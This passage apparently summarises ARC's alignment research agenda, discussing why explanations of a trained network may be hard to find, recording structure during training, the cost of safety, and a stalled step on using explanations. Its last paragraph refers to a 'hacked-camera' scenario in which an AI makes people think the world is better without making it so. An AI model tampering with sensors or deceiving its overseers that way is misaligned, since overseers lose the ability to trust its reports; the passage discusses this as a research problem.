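The gap between the first and third steps is wide, because an explanation can exist without anyone being able to find it. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that an observer can learn only its output for each input. If a network's parameters were like this, studying the finished network would be hopeless. ARC therefore wants to watch the training and record each piece of structure as it appears. In a more exact version of this idea, finding the explanation takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. If the two took equally long, developers would pay about twice as much for a safe model. But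 the researcher says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into an explanation, and that continued failure here would be "a huge red flag".

The sixth step was the original reason for wanting explanations, but the researcher couldn't say how it would work and didn't think anyone else at ARC could either. Work on it is now mostly on hold.

That makes the fifth step more important, and ARC has hardly worked on it recently. The estimator needs a mathematical function that scores outputs or states of the world and distinguishes making the world better from making people think it is better. Without that distinction, even a perfect estimator wouldn't prevent the failure in the hacked-camera story.
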